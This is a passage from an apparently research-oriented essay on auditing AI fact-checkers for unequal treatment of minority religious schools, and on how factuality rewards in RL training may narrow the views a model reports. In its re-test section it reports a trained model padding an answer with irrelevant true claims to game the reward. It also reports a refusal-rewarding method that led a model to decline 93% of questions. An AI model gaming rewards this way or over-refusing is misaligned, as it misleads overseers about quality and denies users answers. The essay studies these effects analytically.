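| Source names | Publishers' names shown, then hidden | The judge distrusts some publishers |

The auditor can also remove the school's name from a claim to test how far the verdict depends on it. These unattributed claims shouldn't count towards D, because "supported" is no longer the right verdict for them. When hiding a publisher's name, the auditor has to leave the school's name in the passage, or the passage won't show whose ruling it describes.

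Searching in the original language is promising. The retrieval system that Khan and colleagues tested was often most accurate about a region when it searched in that region's language, for example in Urdu for claims about Pakistan. Igbo was an exception, with low accuracy throughout, probably because less material is online in Igbo.

If a gap remains when experts choose the passages, it must arise after retrieval. Possible causes include the judge's prior beliefs, which the swapped-reference experiments described earlier could test for, and rules that change the verdict after the judge gives it.

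Changing one stage at a time can miss problems that occur together. For example, Arabic queries help only if the judge can also read Arabic results. The auditor should therefore also start from a version with every stage corrected and put the original stages back one by one.

### How many claims an audit needs

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true unsupported rates for minority and majority positions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, an audit needs about

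n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

claims in each group. With rates of 40% and 25%, this is 7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.0225, or about 149. A two-by-two audit that wants this power at both levels of fame needs 149 claims in each cell, 596 in all. Testing whether the gap itself differs by 15 points between well-known and obscure rulings takes about twice as many.

The formula assumes independent claims, but checks of rulings on one topic tend to succeed or fail together, for instance because the rulings are in the same untranslated chapter. With m claims per topic and a correlation of ρ between their verdicts, the auditor multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Five claims per topic and a correlation of 0.2 raise n from 149 to about 268. Existing datasets often have this problem. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* uses 100 claims from FEVER that belong to only 43 families of related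 claims, so it resamples whole families to estimate uncertainty.

Matching minority and majority claims reduces the sample needed, because it cancels out some of the differences between topics. Suppose the verifier rejects only the minority claim in 22% of pairs, only the majority claim in 7%, and both in 18%. The rejection rates are still 40% for minority claims and 25% for majority claims, but about 99 pairs are enough to detect the difference.

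Comparing many schools raises the required number of claims again, since some gaps will appear by chance. If an audit compares six small schools with one large school, dividing the significance level by six raises the number from 149 to about 230 claims per school. *IslamicMMLU* applied the same correction to its 26 models, which lowered the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0019.

### Fact-checks from six world regions

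*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing audit, though it compares regions rather than positions. It tested three models from 2024 on 600 news statements, 100 from each of six regions. Half were true statements from news outlets in the region, and half were false claims that the news agency AFP had investigated. The table shows how many points more accurate each model was on the Global North (North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific) than on the Global South (Africa, Latin America and the Middle East).

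| Model | Statement alone | With Wikipedia search | With the correct article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3 | 29.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.7 | 16.3 | 1.4 |

Coelho and colleagues conclude that Wikipedia search widens the gap, which is true for Claude and Llama but not for GPT-4o. The gap almost disappears when the models have the correct article, which suggests that the main problem was finding the evidence.

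However, the article made the task very easy. For true statements, it was the article the researchers had taken the statement from, and for false ones it was AFP's fact-check. A passage chosen by an expert from a legal manual would use different words from the claim and wouldn't include a verdict, so a judge could still treat schools unequally even when given the right passage.

The accuracy figures count both "unclear" and "false" as wrong for a true statement, but the models used these labels at different rates. With Wikipedia search, GPT-4o labelled 213 of the 300 true statements "unclear" and 3 "false", while Llama labelled 18 "unclear" and 26 "false". The figures also combine true and false statements within each region, so they don't give a differential unsupported rate.

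The researchers also didn't match the statements by how well known their subjects were, and events in Africa may have less coverage on English Wikipedia than events in North America. The results make it plausible that a verifier with a general knowledge source would do worse on small religious schools, but they can't show that it does, or that the size of a school's following would be the reason.

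### Errors after the evidence arrives

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (November 2026) is the best example of testing stages separately. It follows 293 claims from FEVER, its successor FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC through retrieval, the judge and a set of rules that check the judge's verdict. The main experiments use one small model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. Each claim goes through the system twice, once with a small set of evidence selected by annotators and once with the full collection of Wikipedia pages or archived web documents.

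Moving to the full collections lowered accuracy by 17 to 29 points. On the Wikipedia claims, nearly all of the loss came from claims the evidence couldn't settle. With the small store, the system correctly answered "not enough information" for 24 of 34 such FEVER claims, but with all of Wikipedia, it did so for only 6. It found related pages and mostly gave a firm verdict anyway. A religious audit without fabricated attributions could miss this error, because a verifier that accepts related pages as proof might still score well on correct rulings.

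The small store also revealed errors that better searching can't fix. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that it should have supported or refuted, and in 33 of these cases the judge had the complete evidence. The judge withheld a verdict in 15 of those 33 cases, and in the other 18 it chose a verdict that one of the rules overturned.

One of those rules, which is particularly relevant to religious claims, applied when a claim contained a reporting expression such as "said", "declared" or "according to". A second model call then checked whether the evidence established who had said what and when. The rule withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. It also applied to a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states", because it matched the noun "states" as a reporting verb. A similar rule could make a verifier judge a ruling more harshly when it begins "According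 to the Ibadi school" than when it has no attribution, which would penalise chatbots for attributing rulings properly.

The experiment can't show whether small schools would suffer more, since it used ordinary factual claims with no majority or minority groups. The developers had also used all 293 claims while building the system, so the error rates may not apply to new claims. The main lesson for a religious audit is to save the passages and the judge's original verdict for every claim.

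### Judges with an incomplete record

The study with the most careful controls concerns internet standards, the numbered technical documents that newer ones sometimes replace. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice when an answer cites a document that is no longer in force. For each of 48 replacements they wrote four answers, of which only the first is wrong:

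- one cites the old document after its replacement;
- one cites the new document;
- one cites the old document for a date before its replacement;
- one, the decoy, cites a different old document that a newer one has updated but not replaced.

A judge that objects to every old document would catch the error but fail on the last two answers. Shah and colleagues also counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the right reason.

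The judges then received a record that listed only half of the document replacements. The table shows how many of the 24 unrecorded errors each judge caught. The judges had summaries of both documents throughout.

| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 |
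| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The judges caught far fewer errors with a record that said "No replacement recorded" than with no record, even though the statement was true. Labelling the record as an unverified note restored most of the catches for three judges, but it also brought back their false alarms on the decoys. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of the 48 decoys with the "in force" record and 10 with the note.

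If judges treat a missing record in a religious index the same way, an entry such as "no Ibadi ruling recorded" could lead them to reject a ruling that another passage supports. This is only an analogy, because the experiment tested whether judges miss errors, not whether they reject correct claims. The analogy is also limited because internet standards have an official register of replacements, while religious schools often have to infer from later jurists which rulings have lapsed.

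The four-part design would suit superseded rulings. An auditor could take a ruling that al-Shafi'i gave up after moving to Egypt and write three claims about it. The false claim would be that his school follows the ruling now. The two true claims would be that he held it in Iraq and that the school follows the later ruling. The decoy would be an early ruling that later jurists discussed but kept.

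Matched items can still differ on a feature that nobody thought to match. The researchers matched decoys to replacements on title similarity and dates, but later found that new documents repeated far more of the old document's summary when they replaced it than when they updated it. The judges may have been reacting partly to that resemblance. The results also depended on the particular items. In a pilot with a different set of missing replacements, Claude kept 10 of the 11 catches it had made without a record, while in the main test it kept 9 of 17.

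### No direct measurement yet

No published audit appears to have compared a verifier's verdicts on correctly stated majority and minority positions in religion or ethics, so the extent of unequal treatment is unknown.

Research on AI and religious bias is scarce. A consortium of four American universities counted more than 12,000 papers on bias in AI and found that only 0.2% addressed religion, according to CEFE-AI's *Multi-University Consortium Launches First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026). Most existing work tests chatbots' own answers. Israelsen and colleagues studied advice about conversion. Wingate and colleagues tested how often answers mention religion, and they state that this doesn't measure theological quality. *JaleesBench* (2026), a test of chatbots as spiritual company, describes earlier Islamic benchmarks as measuring what a model "knows or professes".

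An auditor could build a pilot with fairly little work from Atif and colleagues' test set, which would yield 480 attributed claims in English and 480 in Arabic. Swapping the schools' names would create fabricated attributions wherever the schools disagree. Experts would first have to recheck the answers, especially for the schools that the original team knew less well. The pilot would also leave out the Ibadi and Shi'i schools, for which a verifier's coverage may well be worse.

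## What happens when a verifier's verdicts train a model

An auditor who finds that a verifier rejects too many correct Ibadi rulings can fix the published scores. But if developers have already trained a model on those verdicts, the errors may also have changed what the model says.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to one prompt, a program gives each answer a number called its reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The main methods here use versions of an algorithm called GRPO, which compares the answers in each group:

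advantage = the answer's reward − the average reward of its group

Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from the verdicts on that group.

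### Rewarding supported claims

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* turns VeriScore's verdicts into a reward. With F for the supported claims and T for all claims,

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J

The reward has three terms. The first is close to the share of supported claims. The second, weighted by λ, rewards detail. The third, μ times J, is meant to keep answers relevant. J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the untrained model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The main version sets λ to 0 and μ to 0.1, so it has no separate reward for detail. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

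The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 3,000 prompts, then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more, with four answers to each. Llama-3.3-70B extracted the claims from the answers and checked them against Google results. On six test sets, the average share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. Supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, and unsupported ones fell from 22.1 to 10.8.

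Suppose an answer about prayer makes eight correct claims about majority positions, and the verifier has a 90% chance of finding support for each. The expected share of supported claims is 0.90. Adding four correct claims about minority positions, each with a 40% chance of support, lowers the expected share to (7.2 + 1.6) / 12, or about 0.73.

With T + 1 in the denominator, the two values are 0.80 and 0.68. If two answers in a group of four include the minority claims and two don't, the expected advantage is about −0.06 for those that include them and +0.06 for those that don't. Training then favours the answers that leave the minority positions out, although every claim in all four is correct.

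The other terms are too small to reverse this. J can add at most 0.1, which is less than the 0.12 lost. The detail term would make up the difference only if λ were about 0.7, and the largest value the researchers tested was 0.1.

An extra claim raises the first term only if its chance of support is higher than the term's current value, so the threshold rises as training succeeds. For example, a ruling with a 60% chance of support is worth including when answers score 0.45, but not when they score 0.68.

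This follows from the formula. The paper doesn't report which claims the model stopped making. The number of supported claims rose, so the model didn't simply write less, but it could still have replaced hard-to-source claims with easier ones. By contrast, in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), factuality training always reduced the number of claims.

### Rewarding answers that nothing contradicts

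Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a simpler rule called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward:

reward = 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, with eight answers per prompt. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, compared each whole answer with the eight most relevant passages from stored web pages. Its instructions were to give a 1 when an answer contained information that the passages neither mentioned nor contradicted.

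They also trained the same models on the share of claims that VeriScore marked as supported. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval tests general answer quality.

| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| No contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

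The low AlpacaEval score in the second row may not apply to the full formula above, because the version in that row apparently had no relevance term. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a judge preferred the trained model's answers 54.4% of the time when the formula included that term and 43.5% when it didn't.

In the prayer example, the contradiction rule would not penalize four minority claims that no page mentions. The verifier also reads the whole answer, so no extraction step can remove a school's name.

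The model can still be penalised for stating a minority ruling without saying who holds it. If it writes "Worshippers may combine the noon and afternoon prayers because of rain" and most of the retrieved pages contradict this, the verifier would probably give the entire answer a 0. Adding "In the Shafi'i school" should prevent this, but so would leaving the ruling out, and the reward doesn't favour either option.

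Attributed claims can also be penalized if the judge mistakes a Hanafi page for a refutation of a Shafi'i claim. Suppose, using invented error rates, that it wrongly finds a contradiction in 2% of majority claims and 10% of minority ones, independently. An answer with only the eight majority claims then earns the reward with probability 0.98⁸, or 0.85. Adding the four minority claims lowers this to 0.56, a bigger drop than under the first design. Chen and colleagues tried a softer version that rewarded the share of uncontradicted claims, but the model exploited it by writing true statements that were less relevant.

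A model can learn to make fewer claims that the verifier finds no support for, even when the reward tolerates them. In biographies, total claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model learned to filter out what it was unsure of. But their test counted every unsupported claim as incorrect, so some of the lost claims may have been true. If a model is less sure about small schools, it may well drop their rulings first.

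### Prompts with fewer than three documents

Chen and colleagues discarded every prompt for which they retrieved fewer than three documents, because sparse evidence is often too weak to verify an answer. This precaution is sensible, since even an invented answer would receive a score of 1 if there were no relevant pages.

A question about a little-known Ibadi jurist would also probably never enter training. The model would then respond to such questions with habits it learned on better-covered subjects, including declining to answer. The trained Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set about both famous and obscure subjects.

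The three-document rule applies to each prompt as a whole, so a general question about praying in the rain would easily pass even if every retrieved page came from the larger schools. The researchers found the pages by searching Google with each prompt's reference response. If that response gave only the majority ruling, the pages probably did too, and the verifier would check a Shafi'i answer against them. The filter may therefore remove questions specifically about a small school but keep general questions on which the larger schools' pages contradict that school. The paper doesn't report which subjects the filter removed.

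### What happened on re-test

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, from October 2026, tried to reproduce five training methods, including the one that rewards supported claims. It could not fully reproduce any of them, and none substantially improved on the untrained model when compared on the same set of tests.

This is weak evidence against the supported-claims method in particular, because the researchers ran only 11% of the original training steps and trained a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Their share of supported claims in biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, compared with a published rise from 25.9% to 47.1%.

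*Only Say What You Know* retrained models with two rewards, including the contradiction-only reward. Average VeriScore changed by less than one point for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and rose by more than six points for Llama-3.1-8B. The benefit seems to depend heavily on the starting model.

The reproduction also found that a model can earn the supported-claims reward by padding its answers. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a trained model wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the main term of the reward. The model was trained without the relevance term, but that term could have changed the reward by only 0.1.

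About 36% of the method's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. Training may not have caused this, since other methods' biographies included them about as often, and removing irrelevant claims also lowered the untrained model's score. Still, a model trained this way could score higher by replacing a disputed ruling with general facts about prayer.

Two researchers checked 300 of VeriScore's verdicts by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. They had deliberately balanced the groups of claims in the sample, so the rates in ordinary answers may differ. The subject's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, so a reward based on that article alone would penalise many more true claims than one based on web search.

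Another method in the reproduction, KnowRL, rewards refusals. It gives 2 points for an answer the judge marks correct, −1 for one it marks wrong and 1 for declining. If the judge marks an answer correct with probability p, attempting it earns an average of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, points, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. A correct minority ruling that the judge accepts 40% of the time would earn 0.2 points on average, compared with 1 for declining.

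On 500 short questions, KnowRL's released model raised its accuracy on the questions it attempted from 2.0% to 5.7%. But it declined to answer 93% of the 500, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

### Training without a search

Searching for evidence on every claim during training is slow, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, did the searches beforehand. They had the starting model answer each question eight times, extracted the claims and checked them against a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. They filtered out duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims and put the rest on a checklist for the question. They also used supported and refuted claims to train a small model to estimate whether a claim is true. They left claims with too little evidence out of both the checklist and the small model's training data.

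During reinforcement learning, the reward combines three main parts:

recall = checklist items the answer states correctly / all checklist items

precision = items it states correctly / items it states correctly or contradicts

truthfulness = the small model's average score for the answer's claims

The best version gave these parts weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, with smaller terms for format, length and general quality. It raised the FActScore of Qwen2.5-14B from 46.8% to 61.2%. On LongWiki, a set of long questions based on Wikipedia, recall rose slightly, from 0.661 to 0.681. When Li and colleagues used the truthfulness part alone, recall fell to 0.369, so the checklist seems to keep answers from becoming too cautious.

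Leaving out claims with too little evidence is fairer than calling them false, but it doesn't put minority rulings on the checklist. A ruling is included only if it appears in one of the starting model's eight answers, Wikipedia supports it and the filter rates it as important. An answer gets no recall credit for an Ibadi ruling that fails any of these conditions. If the checklist contains an unattributed majority ruling, a minority ruling may be counted as contradicting it.

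Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce gaps and errors in the starting model. They expect the Wikipedia checks to correct some of the errors, but those checks can't add a position that the model never stated.

### Does factuality training narrow the range of views?

No study appears to have measured whether factuality rewards change how many religious or ethical positions a model reports. The closest experiment concerns politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score answers for use in later training, to prefer true statements to false ones. They removed the little political content they found in the training data, then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements.

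The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Training on apparently neutral facts can therefore affect how a reward model scores contested opinions, though Fulay and colleagues couldn't explain why. They didn't use the reward models to train a chatbot, and they found a preference for one side, which is different from a narrower range of views.

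Other studies measure the range of answers models give but don't isolate the effect of factuality rewards. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compared models from eight families before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Each model answered each of 64 versions of a question about solving climate change 50 times. Post-training made renewable energy more common in the answers and alternative economic systems less common. In the larger post-trained models, the odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times those in the raw models.

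*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced the open model Olmo 3 through each training stage and found that the loss of diversity depended on the training data as well as the method. However, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that newer models generally made more diverse claims than older ones, though their claims were still less diverse than web search results.

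Reinforcement learning can also bring out rare knowledge. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), models learned to answer questions that they had failed in all 128 attempts before training. The models occasionally produced a correct answer during training, and the reward reinforced it. A verifier that reliably recognised minority rulings might bring out knowledge of them in the same way.

But a reward can reinforce the ruling only if it appears in the model's answers. If 5% of a model's answers mention the Shafi'i ruling, then 66% of the time, none in a group of eight will mention it. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski et al., 2026) shows mathematically that correct answers missing from a group can become less likely, even when the reward is accurate and correct answers become more likely overall.

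A before-and-after test would train four copies of one model on the same prompts, each with a different reward. Researchers would reward one copy for supported claims, one for the absence of contradictions and one according to verdicts from experts in each school. They would reward the fourth only for general quality, to show what changes without factual verdicts. Each version would need several training runs, since results vary by chance.

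Before and after training, every copy would answer the same open questions many times, such as "May worshippers combine prayers because of rain?" Experts would list the positions that recognised schools hold and mark which ones each answer reports correctly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two suitable measures:

coverage of views = listed positions the model reports / all listed positions

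validity = listed positions the model reports / all positions it reports

The four Sunni schools hold three positions on the rain prayers. If a model's answers included all three before training and only two afterwards, its coverage of views would fall from 1 to 0.67. Validity would stay at 1 unless the answers also included a position that no school holds. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses OP-Bench to measure how well answers represent different groups of opinions, and this benchmark could supply questions outside religion.

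The researchers should report the change for minority positions minus the change for majority ones, and compare it with the same figure for the general-quality copy. They should also compare minority rulings that a search finds easily with ones it usually misses. If the model mainly drops the rulings that searches usually miss, poor search coverage is the likely cause.

Finally, they should ask the model directly what each school holds. If it still answers these questions correctly but mentions the Shafi'i ruling less often in open answers, users could recover the ruling by asking for every school's view. If the direct answers get worse too, better prompts are unlikely to be enough to recover it.
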